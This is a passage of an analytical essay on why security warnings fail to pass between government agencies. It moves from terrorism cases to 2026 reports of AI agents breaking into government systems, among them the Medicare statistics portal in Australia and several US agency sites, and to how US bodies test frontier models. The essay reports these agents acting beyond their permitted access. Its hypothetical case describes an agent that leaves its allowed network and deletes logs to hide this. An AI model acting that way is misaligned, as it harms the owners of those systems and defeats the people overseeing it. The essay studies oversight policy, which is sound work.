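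The critics have a point about the measure. The subcommittee mainly judged reports sent up to Washington, while much of a centre's work is helping local police and passing tips directly to the FBI. Plots are also rare. Even if about three in every 386 such reports exposed a plot on average, a set of 386 would contain none about one time in 20. The reports' lateness and poor quality are stronger evidence against the centres than the absence of a thwarted attack, although this evidence describes the centres as they were in 2010. The District's centre did pass on useful warnings before January 2021.

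### Sharing orders, postings and protected channels

Orders to share information address the problem of classification, and agencies now share far more than they did in 2001. The orders have done less to help people find what they need. In 2010 the Intelligence Community Review Panel found that many officers did not know what data existed or how to get it. Federal Aviation Administration officers complained that their analysts had limited access to threat reports because their agency did not belong to the intelligence community. A similar problem existed in the weeks before September 2001.

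The old obstacle also persists for people outside that community. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office reported on the Secret Service's preparations for Donald Trump's rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, a year earlier. Ten days before the rally, senior Secret Service officials had received classified intelligence about a threat to his life. They did not tell the federal and local officers planning security, because the service had no process for sharing classified threats that it did not consider imminent. The threat seems to have had nothing to do with the gunman who wounded Trump, but the officers protecting him still needed to know how much danger he was in.

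After January 2021 the FBI required its field offices to post reports like the 5 January ones to a platform that other police forces can read. This deals with the mailing list that nobody was watching, but it does less about the tips that staff never turned into a report.

Joint postings, in which an agency lends staff to another, should reduce distrust and fear of losing jurisdiction. The panel found that contact between agencies often depended on staff knowing each other personally. In urgent cases, phoning someone at the centre that ran the watchlist could cut the time for a decision from days to hours. The panel recommended compulsory staff exchanges, including managers, between the two rival counterterrorism centres, and proposed that every analyst complete one joint project in each appraisal period.

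But a posting helps only if the person has the authority to pass information on and colleagues who will follow it up. The FBI agent at the CIA in January 2000 had seen the hijacker's visa but could not send the report. Nidal Hasan, an army major, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, on 5 November 2009. The FBI's San Diego office had asked its Washington office about him that January. Washington replied on 27 May that its checks of FBI and Defense Department databases had found nothing against him, and that the army had just promoted him. Neither office's joint terrorism task force had army counterintelligence officers supporting it. Because Hasan had been in contact with Anwar al-Aulaqi, an extremist preacher later linked to the Detroit plot, the missing expertise may have mattered more than the missing data.

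Recorded dissent addresses credibility by letting readers see who disagrees and how strong the evidence is. The 2002 estimate on Iraq printed its dissents in full, but its headline reported how many agencies agreed. A 2021 assessment of the origin of Covid-19 gave more useful information. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure with low confidence, one agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three reached no conclusion. In January 2025 the CIA, which had been undecided, favoured a research-related origin, also with low confidence. Readers can see from this how little anyone knows, but it doesn't show that dissenters now get a fairer hearing when a decision is urgent.

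Protected channels address blame by lowering the penalty for raising a doubtful concern. The panel proposed a "safe harbor" for officers who handle information about Americans, so that no one could get into trouble for following a clear official guide. It had met many officers who probably had the authority they needed but held back to be safe.

American aviation has run such a channel since 1976. Pilots and controllers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA, which can punish them, does not use the reports for enforcement and usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. NASA has no claim on the FAA's work, so the arrangement also reduces the fear of losing jurisdiction.

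A reporting system still needs someone to act on what it collects. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. That March the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 cases they had been less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The board drew on voluntary reports and the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) own data. Pilots had spoken up and the government held the evidence, but the FAA had not changed the helicopter route. It changed the route permanently soon after the board's recommendation, but after 67 deaths it would probably have accepted the same advice from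 any source.

### What more sharing costs

*Intelligence Failures* (2005), by the economist Luis Garicano and the judge Richard Posner, examines the reforms and compares the September 11 attacks, a real threat that agencies missed, with Iraq's supposed weapons, a false threat that agencies believed in. An arrangement that makes one error less likely tends to make the other more likely. Sharing more information can bring more false alarms and make it less clear who is responsible. It can also encourage analysts to copy one another, which removes the benefit of a second opinion.

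The earlier example of an agency watching 10,000 cases, 100 of them real threats, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a second agency, equally good and independent of the first, watches the same cases.

| When the government raises an alarm | Real threats caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the one agency watching does | 80 | 990 | 7.5 per cent |
| When either of two agencies does | 96 | 1,881 | 4.9 per cent |
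| Only when both agencies do | 64 | 99 | 39 per cent |

Letting either agency raise the alarm catches 16 more threats but adds almost 900 false alarms. Whether this helps depends on how many alarms officials can follow up. If they have time for 1,000 and can't tell which are most likely to be real, they will reach about 75 real threats with one agency watching but only about 49 when either of two can raise the alarm. The additional warnings would make the country less safe unless the government also hired more people to check them.

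After the Detroit attempt, agencies nominated so many more people for the watchlists that the Intelligence Community Review Panel feared they were creating a new noise problem. Before the attempt, the National Counterterrorism Center had been due to lose about 35 posts.

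## How notices of AI agents' intrusions reached governments in 2026

In 2026 governments began to receive a kind of warning less familiar to them than terrorism warnings. AI companies reported that their own agents had entered government computer systems without permission. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task with little human direction. The best-documented case is Australian, because the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Although the notice came from a company rather than a rival agency, it reached only one public body at first, and several others needed it.

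### Ninety-two days

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an AI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal of Australian health statistics. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agent on questions about medical spending. Services Australia ran the portal as part of its work on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

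Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing its agents' past activity, which it began doing after a group of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, *Information Age*, uses the released messages to reconstruct what happened next.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security problems. The team described a "security vulnerability", said an OpenAI model had found it, and offered to brief the agency's staff.

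Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, during a daily sweep of the inbox. The email had been there for nearly 36 hours, so the team probably missed it on Thursday. The team began checking the claim on Monday 14 September. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave its other technology executives early notice that day, and analysts worked on the problem overnight. On Tuesday the team confirmed that the weakness was real. Services Australia then told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, the electronic intelligence and cyber security agency.

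The Prime Minister's office learned of the notice on Saturday 19 September, nine days after it arrived. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, the coordinator's office and the AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models for the government, learned of it the same day.

| Period | Days | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | In OpenAI's records, though its security team may not have found it until near the end |
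| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | With OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | With Services Australia |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | With Services Australia and the cyber security centre |

OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 92 days. It told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*) that it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a parliamentary inquiry the same reason in October, but said the company had learned it was better to report early with partial information.

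OpenAI had at least one chance to tell someone senior in the Australian government about the breach before the email. About a week earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, who oversees the Australian Signals Directorate, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of other outlets' reports. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

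Even after the notice reached ministers, they were unsure what the agent had done. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government became confident only after officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). That was 12 days after OpenAI had offered to brief Services Australia. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September and complained about the delay and the choice of a public inbox. OpenAI apologised a few days later.

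### What the review recommended

On the day of the announcement, the government published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. They included questions about roles, information-sharing and "escalation pathways" within the government, and about what AI companies should have to report.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of them. They say the government should "consider" making AI companies report safety incidents within a fixed time. It should also explore protecting those who report promptly, much as existing rules limit how Australian agencies can use what a company volunteers about a cyber attack. Another recommendation asks officials to consider making it a crime for a company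 to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. Accepting the recommendations did not create a duty to report or set a date for one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to bring an AI bill to parliament in 2027 and to set up a regulator.

The recommendation most relevant to warnings between agencies is to give government agencies clearer instructions on when to report and escalate a vulnerability or an incident. Head Topics links this to the four days that Services Australia took, after reading the email, to investigate and tell the Australian Signals Directorate.

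The government did not publish the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Marles nonetheless said the report showed that Australia had very good cyber protections and that the agencies responsible were "among the best in the world", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Nobody outside the government can check this. Services Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate, the coordinator and the AI Safety Institute all took part in the review, so the bodies that had handled the notice helped judge their own conduct. Shin Bet also judged its own conduct when it investigated its warnings about Hamas.

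Services Australia has said little in its own defence. Its best evidence is the released messages, which show staff working through the email in a sensible order, though not quickly.

### Whether rivalry explains the delay

Delay at the company, routine checking at the agency and a badly addressed email can together explain this whole record. Rivalry may still have played a part, but showing that would require evidence these three causes don't explain.

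Secrecy is the easiest explanation to set aside, because OpenAI sent an ordinary email to a public inbox about a portal of non-sensitive statistics, and no rule stopped Services Australia from forwarding it. Classification was a factor only at the end, as the government's reason for withholding the review's findings.

Services Australia also took the email seriously. It spent two working days checking the claim, which was sensible because anyone could write to that inbox. Still, it could have passed the message on as unconfirmed while it checked. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a breach by its own product, so the main doubt was whether it had really sent the email, and a phone call could have settled that. Everyone in the chain seems to have wanted to establish the facts before telling the next person. OpenAI took 29 days to do this, and Services Australia took four more after reading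 the email, repeating some of the same work.

The agency told the cyber security centre about the breach on the day it was confirmed, even though the risk of blame gave it a reason to keep quiet. Its portal was dated, and Marles said the information in it had not been behind "a particularly high fence". McDonald had also told other executives before his team had confirmed anything. People who hoped to hide an embarrassment would probably not have shared the news so early. Government staff did worry that OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready, but that worry was about presentation and came too late to slow the notice.

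Fear of blame is not clearly a better explanation for OpenAI's silence in August, because the company did write. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if it had not. By the earlier calculation, a sender who cares only about blame and is unlikely to be found out says nothing. OpenAI therefore either cared about more than blame or thought the Hugging Face affair had made discovery more likely.

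The public evidence doesn't show that anyone held back the information in the four days after 15 September, when it had to pass between departments and a quarrel over jurisdiction was most likely. The Australian Signals Directorate is in the defence portfolio, the coordinator works in the Department of Home Affairs, and the AI Safety Institute is in the industry department. None of them risked losing responsibilities by passing on news of a minor breach at a benefits agency. An official at the cyber security centre looking at a repaired weakness in a statistics website could reasonably have thought that the Prime Minister's office did not need to know that week.

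That leaves mission, which fits best. The email reported that a website had a security hole and that an AI agent had broken into a government system without being asked. Fixing the hole was the job of Services Australia's staff, and they started before they had finished checking. The agent's behaviour was the actual warning, since the same kind of agent might get into something more important next time, but nobody at the agency was responsible for acting on it. Marles immediately recognised the warning when he spoke publicly about the breach, calling it "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards". By his account, this was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems.

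The AI Safety Institute was the natural place to send such a message, but the government had announced it less than a year earlier, and staff who check an inbox for software faults may not have thought of it. OpenAI made that oversight more likely by describing the matter as a vulnerability and writing to the people who deal with vulnerabilities. Writing to the cyber security centre as well would have saved five days, and copying in the institute would have saved nine.

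Services Australia was also habitually slow. A national audit in 2025 found that it had processed only 27 per cent of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The agency recorded 11,413 privacy incidents in the final year, or about 31 a day. These cases went through a different process from vulnerability reports, so the audit is only weak evidence about September 2026, but it shows that the delay could be explained without a rival agency.

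The nine-day delay seems to have done no harm, because the agent's access had ended in June. It would have mattered if the agent had still been in the system or had reached patients' records.

Albanese said in September that the government would take advice on whether to refer the breach to the Australian Federal Police. The force knew about the breach, which had been in the newspapers, but it later told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

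### Separate notices in the United States

OpenAI's agents had also targeted American government sites. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reported the disclosure on 28 September and noted that former officials had warned of such unintended intrusions in August. OpenAI notified the Education Department, the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, and the Securities and Exchange Commission one by one.

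Sending each agency its own notice is a sensible way to get security holes repaired, since each agency knows its own systems, but it hides the pattern across agencies. An Education Department official who reads that an agent tried and failed to break into a website learns of a small problem that is already over. It takes all three notices to see that one company's agents repeatedly went beyond what people asked of them, at agencies with little in common except that they publish data. The FBI and ATF had the same problem when they kept separate records of bombings.

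Civilian federal agencies have to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, so it could have seen the notices together. It is not publicly known whether its staff did so or treated them as three minor entries. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, created that October, has since taken up incident reporting.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing. His office is the body known to have come closest to a full count of incidents. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that cites NBC News, the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, 27 of which it had made public. Inc. Russia reports that, by the state's account, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations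 of intrusions, most of which had not been public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, and says the suit singles it out for a problem that every large developer has.

If the figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents, and a government that relied on published reports would have badly underestimated how often agents escaped. California's investigators learned the larger number several months after the first intrusions, by questioning the company to bring a case about past conduct. That is useful, but an office that received each notice as it arrived could tell other agencies what to look for.

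By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world, but it was still searching its records for other incidents. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that in future the company would make sure several parts of a government heard about an incident, which depends on the company knowing which parts to tell. OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer, told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and conceded that for now they decide for themselves whether to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters.

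## Which mechanisms would act on an AI warning in the United States

The notices that Australian and American agencies received in 2026 came from companies that had found trouble in their own records. A government can also look for danger itself by testing AI models before their release. Two agencies in the United States now run such tests, so one may hold a warning that the other needs.

One mechanism is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Under President Biden it was the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then changed the name again in autumn 2026 after the president told officials to call AI "super intelligence". The office has no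 legal power over AI companies, which let it test their models by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed up first, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards. These help testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

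The other is the NSA. Its role comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

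### Two tests that disagree

Suppose a company gives CAISSI and the NSA a new model 30 days before its release. CAISSI's testers run the model as an agent 60 times on a long programming task inside a closed network. In nine runs, the agent leaves the part of the network it is allowed to use and deletes the logs that would have shown this. The NSA's benchmark measures how well the model finds and exploits software flaws on request, and the model scores below the threshold. CAISSI's testers want the company to delay the release until someone knows why the agent behaves this way.

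The case is hypothetical, and its description of the NSA's secret benchmark is a guess based on the wording of the order. Both results could be correct, because a model with mediocre hacking skills can still enter systems it was not told to enter and remove the traces.

CAISI can't stop the release, so its testers would have to persuade the company, the NSA's director or someone senior at the Commerce Department or the White House. The government does have a powerful tool in export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but by the article's account its results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and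 business leaders.

The ratings below show how likely each mechanism is to stop or weaken CAISSI's warning. "Strong" means that events in 2026 showed the mechanism at work among the agencies that oversee AI, "weak" means that they showed little sign of it, and "unknown" means that there isn't enough public evidence to tell. Applying these ratings to the invented case is inference, because no public record describes the NSA receiving such a warning.

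### Who gets to test the models

The evidence is strongest for disputes over jurisdiction. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources and reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that in June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director at the White House, told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the executive order into effect. Some officials complained that the order had directed a new group to do work that CAISSI was already doing. Some also took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. The White House also had CAISSI take down its announcement of the May agreements.

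On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its 15 addressees include the head of the government's personnel office but not the commerce secretary. The NSA and the director of national intelligence write the standard methods for testing AI in national security work under the memorandum.

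An innocent explanation for the omission is that the memorandum mainly concerns AI that soldiers and spies use, while CAISSI mostly tests models that companies plan to sell to the public. But the memorandum also directs the Defense Department (which the administration calls the War Department), the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies. These may include joint exercises in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, which is close to what CAISSI does.

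In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that his agency wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The remark is weaker evidence of rivalry than it sounds, because Kosiba was talking partly about getting better tools for NSA staff, and an agency can want to use every model without trying to be the only one that tests them.

In the example, an NSA official who accepts CAISSI's finding concedes that the sidelined civilian office caught something the new test missed. A member of Congress could cite that as a reason to give the work back to CAISSI. The turf model described earlier predicts the most trouble when one agency can do a task adequately and another can do it better. According to Transformer, many people think CAISSI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so it may well be the better one at this task.

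The rating is strong, with two reservations. First, the dispute on record was between the cyber director's office and officials sympathetic to CAISSI, and nobody has reported that the NSA rejected CAISSI's work. Second, the order required the three agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they designed the test. Commerce is missing only from the list of officials whom the NSA's director consults before deciding whether a model is covered, which is the decision CAISSI's warning would need to change.

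### A secret test and a public one

Classification would hardly affect CAISSI's warning to the NSA. CAISSI's own findings do not start out secret, and no known rule forbids its testers from calling the NSA. Its agreements with companies allow it to test in classified settings, and it presumably has some staff with clearances.

NSA officials could truthfully reply that the model was below the threshold without describing the tasks they had set it. CAISSI's testers would then not know whether the NSA had looked for the same behaviour and failed to find it, which would count against their finding, or had never looked, which would have no bearing on it. This is the problem of a conclusion shared without its source, except that here the sender of the warning is left guessing.

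The order does allow the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so in the example the company might see both results before either agency saw the other's. The company would have an obvious reason to repeat the NSA's result.

Secrecy has also removed a way for warnings to bypass the agencies. When CAISSI published its assessments, a hospital regulator or a congressional aide could read them without anybody's permission. The White House finished the framework for the voluntary tests by the beginning of August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive",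 but the public has little other information about the tests. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI's reports had stopped.

An agency has good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret from companies and the public. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry the government. These are much weaker reasons for withholding the benchmark from another federal office that tests the same models.

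Classification would therefore be a weak mechanism when CAISI sends the warning and a strong one from then on. It would do more to keep the two agencies from finding out why they disagree than to keep them from learning that they disagree.

### A danger that fits nobody's description

Suppose the finding circulates anyway. Officials would read it in terms of their own work, and the table gives a guess at how.

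| Agency | What its work leads its staff to ask | How they might read the finding |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Is the model a dangerous hacker? | It is below the threshold, so there is nothing to do |
| CISA | Which civilian systems need repair? | Nobody has broken into a real system, so there is nothing to patch |
| Energy Department | Could the model help someone build a nuclear weapon? | The finding has nothing to do with weapons |
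| NIST, CAISSI's parent body | How should people measure this behaviour? | Somebody should write a better test |

Each agency could defend its response by its own standards, but none would address the possibility that the company is about to release an agent that escapes its limits and hides the fact.

The June documents support this guess. Under the executive order, a model can be designated only for its hacking ability. The memorandum defines AI incident response as dealing with "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including malfunctions and attacks. This definition is a poor fit for an agent that performs well while doing something nobody asked for. The memorandum does require that the AI systems national security agencies adopt be controllable, but an official could meet this requirement by refusing to buy the model, without warning anyone else.

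Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter, are covered even less, because the White House told developers in August that it would leave them out of the programme. If CAISI found the same behaviour in an open-weight model, the NSA would have no result of its own to compare with the finding, and possibly nobody whose job was to read it.

In late August CNN found little agreement at the White House about who was responsible for overseeing AI, and quoted a policy expert who called the arrangements "somewhat of a mess right now". In the version of the report carried by KEYT, a local television station, administration officials defended dividing the work among the cyber director's office, Commerce, the Treasury and the Pentagon as right for a technology that affects so many industries. Landau's argument for redundancy partly supports this defence. But overlap protects against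 a missed danger only if at least two agencies look for the same danger, and here each agency may be looking for a different one.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon had concerns about safety at Anthropic, its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. A source told Axios that companies trusted him as a sober actor. A tester several levels down in the Commerce Department probably can't go to a trusted cabinet secretary the way a large company can.

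The best evidence against this mechanism is a paper that the NSA, CAISSI, CISA and other agencies issued jointly in October. It calls the danger an "SI control incident", meaning that agents take "significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent" (NSA 2026). Examples include agents that bypass restrictions to reach systems they have no permission to use. If NSA officials had read CAISSI's finding after October, they would at least have had a category for it.

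But the definition covers only harm that has happened, and nine escapes inside a closed test network have no impact on the real world, though they are a sign that an incident may come. The paper also advises companies on what to do, and the NSA's announcement of it makes no agency responsible for the incidents. On 17 November, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Michael Rounds, a Republican, were still asking the administration to "assign agency responsibilities" for a related problem, AI-enabled attacks on computer systems. They wrote that a coordinated national strategy was missing.

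Mission therefore rates as a strong mechanism, though weaker than it was before October. The case for it relies more on inference than the case for jurisdiction does, because it rests on how officials would probably read documents, not on how they are known to have handled a finding.

### Running the test again

Disagreements about a model should be easier to settle than most disputes between agencies, because a tester can give the same model the same task again, while nobody can replay an informant's conversation with a plotter. If CAISI handed over its tasks and records, NSA officials could check the claim without trusting the people who made it.

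To check CAISI's result, NSA officials would need the same version of the model, the software that lets it act as an agent, and enough runs. If the agent misbehaves 15 per cent of the time, as it did in CAISI's test, there is about a one in five chance that ten runs would show no misbehaviour. With 20 runs, the chance falls to about one in 25. Officials who saw no misbehaviour in ten runs could honestly conclude that CAISI was wrong. They could reach the same conclusion if the company had given CAISI a version with weaker safeguards and given them the ordinary one.

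Officials who can't use an AI model have to judge a finding by who sent it. In 2026, access was uneven and depended on decisions that neither CISA nor the NSA controlled. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA, one of the three agencies in charge of the new test, got full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in about the second week of June. Anthropic had been giving the model to selected partners since April. Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

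Agencies would also have little time to act on a warning. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. The CIA and the Energy Department disagreed about Iraq's aluminium tubes for about 17 months before the CIA's director heard of the dispute. A developer releasing a model every 49 days would release about ten in that time.

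NSA officials would also have fair reasons to doubt CAISSI's finding. After June, CAISSI stood to gain from showing that its tests caught what the NSA's had missed. It is also small, and Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that it lacked the staff and computing power that large companies have for rigorous testing. These reasons justify asking for the records and rerunning the test, but not dismissing the finding.

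Officials' doubts about CAISI's leadership had more to do with its ties to a company. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to direct it, but he was out within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Commerce's explanation that it decided to go in a different direction while he was still being hired. According to the Hindustan Times' reprint, the White House abruptly asked him to resign, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

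His past employment at Anthropic might have been a reason for some caution about CAISSI's warnings. Anthropic publicly urged leading developers that June to consider a coordinated pause, so a finding that delayed a competitor's release would have served both the company's commercial interest and its public position. A finding against one of Anthropic's own models would have gone against its commercial interest and deserved more trust. In either case, rerunning the test would have been a better way to check the finding than looking at his employment record.

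His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The order to stop publishing came about two months after his appointment. CAISSI's standing should have improved under him if distrust of Anthropic had been the main obstacle, so the order suggests that the main obstacle was jurisdiction. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISSI's acting director.

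The effect of credibility is unknown. A few officials evidently distrusted one man's connections, but no public evidence shows what the NSA's analysts think of CAISSI's tests. Much also depends on whether those analysts could get access to the same model.

### The cost of holding a release

An agency that delays a model visibly harms a company with politically influential allies. If it clears the model, any resulting harm may come much later, and investigators may not trace it to one test result. The president had made his preference clear when he called off the first signing of the June order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order he eventually signed gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90, according to R&D World. The memorandum issued three days later directed national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without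 delay".

CAISSI's lack of independence could add to the pressure. Two former government officials quoted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, said the centre's officials were asked in November to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre's findings could be changed or muted to suit the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because testers who report to the White House have a more direct route to someone who can act, but also more reason to worry about what that person wants to hear.

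By the earlier calculation of blame, the halt in publication would lead officials to withhold more warnings, even if nobody intended it, because omissions are less likely to be discovered. Suppose a false alarm brings blame of 10, since needlessly delaying a release is expensive, and withholding a true warning brings 100 if discovered. If CAISSI published its assessments and everyone could see what it had left out, discovery would be nearly certain and an official would report any warning more than 9 per cent likely to be true. With confidential assessments and a 30 per cent chance of discovery, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. These figures are invented, but a lower chance of discovery raises the threshold whatever the figures.

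Officials' actions in 2026 fit the blame-and-credit explanation poorly. The administration blocked Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, so it was willing to hold a release when influential people were worried. Anthropic was out of favour, which may have made it easier to block Mythos and Fable, but OpenAI was not. The summer's break-ins by AI agents probably also made it riskier to ignore a warning. The incentive is clear, but no one has shown that CAISSI's staff changed or withheld a finding, so blame and credit rate as weak for now. The informal reporting line is only a few weeks old, though, and such arrangements leave few documents.

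### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also has no power to regulate, but its findings seem to have more influence. Estimates put its budget at almost six to eight times CAISSI's, and Transformer counts more than three times as many staff. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. These links should make it easier for a security official to believe an AISI finding and harder to dismiss it as another organisation's work. The companies' own reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISSI found. That may be due more to money than to organisation, and no public case shows how a British security agency handled an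 AISI result that contradicted its own. AISI's main weakness is its dependence on access to American models. Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that in September the American cyber director's office asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. AISI did test Astra before its release, but it may not have had access to the others.

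### One official with several posts

American arrangements had begun to change by the end of November. In the October paper, the NSA and CAISSI agreed on more than a definition. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that they advised developers to write policies for shutting down a model or a test, to let outside auditors check their controls, and to have executives decide when to pause or restart a project. They also warned against relying only on other AI systems to watch an agent. This is good evidence that the agencies' staff can work together. It is only a mild test of rivalry, however, because neither agency gives up authority by advising companies, whereas the NSA would give up some by accepting CAISSI's result over its own.

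Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has called incident reporting a central priority, and the force is considering whether to make it compulsory, according to MeriTalk (2026). Clayton said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". As an example of how this could work, he cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said the government had immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat.

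A reporting system of this kind would help with notices like the ones about the Medicare portal, which reached one agency at a time. It might do nothing for the worked example, in which CAISSI's testers, rather than a company reporting an intrusion, have found a behaviour in a laboratory before anything has gone wrong outside. To cover such a warning, the force's rules would have to include results from the government's own tests.

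In November the White House also made Clayton acting national cyber director while Kirsten Davies, its choice for the post, waits for Senate confirmation (Stanciuc, 2026, *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*). He now oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, leads the body that will recommend who does what on AI, and runs the office that told CAISSI to stop publishing. Before September 2001 nobody had that kind of authority across the FBI and the CIA. If CAISSI's finding reached him, he could ask the NSA to rerun the test, have the classified result shown to CAISSI's testers and decide which agency should deal with the company.

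The same concentration removes the second chance that a separate reporting chain gives a warning. If every disagreement about a model goes to Clayton, who is also busy, a warning he misjudges or never reads has nowhere else to go inside the executive branch. In the week he took the cyber post, The New York Times reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system used by the CIA and his own office, and some of its sources believed the hackers had used an AI tool. He would have to judge warnings about such attacks while leading an office affected by one.

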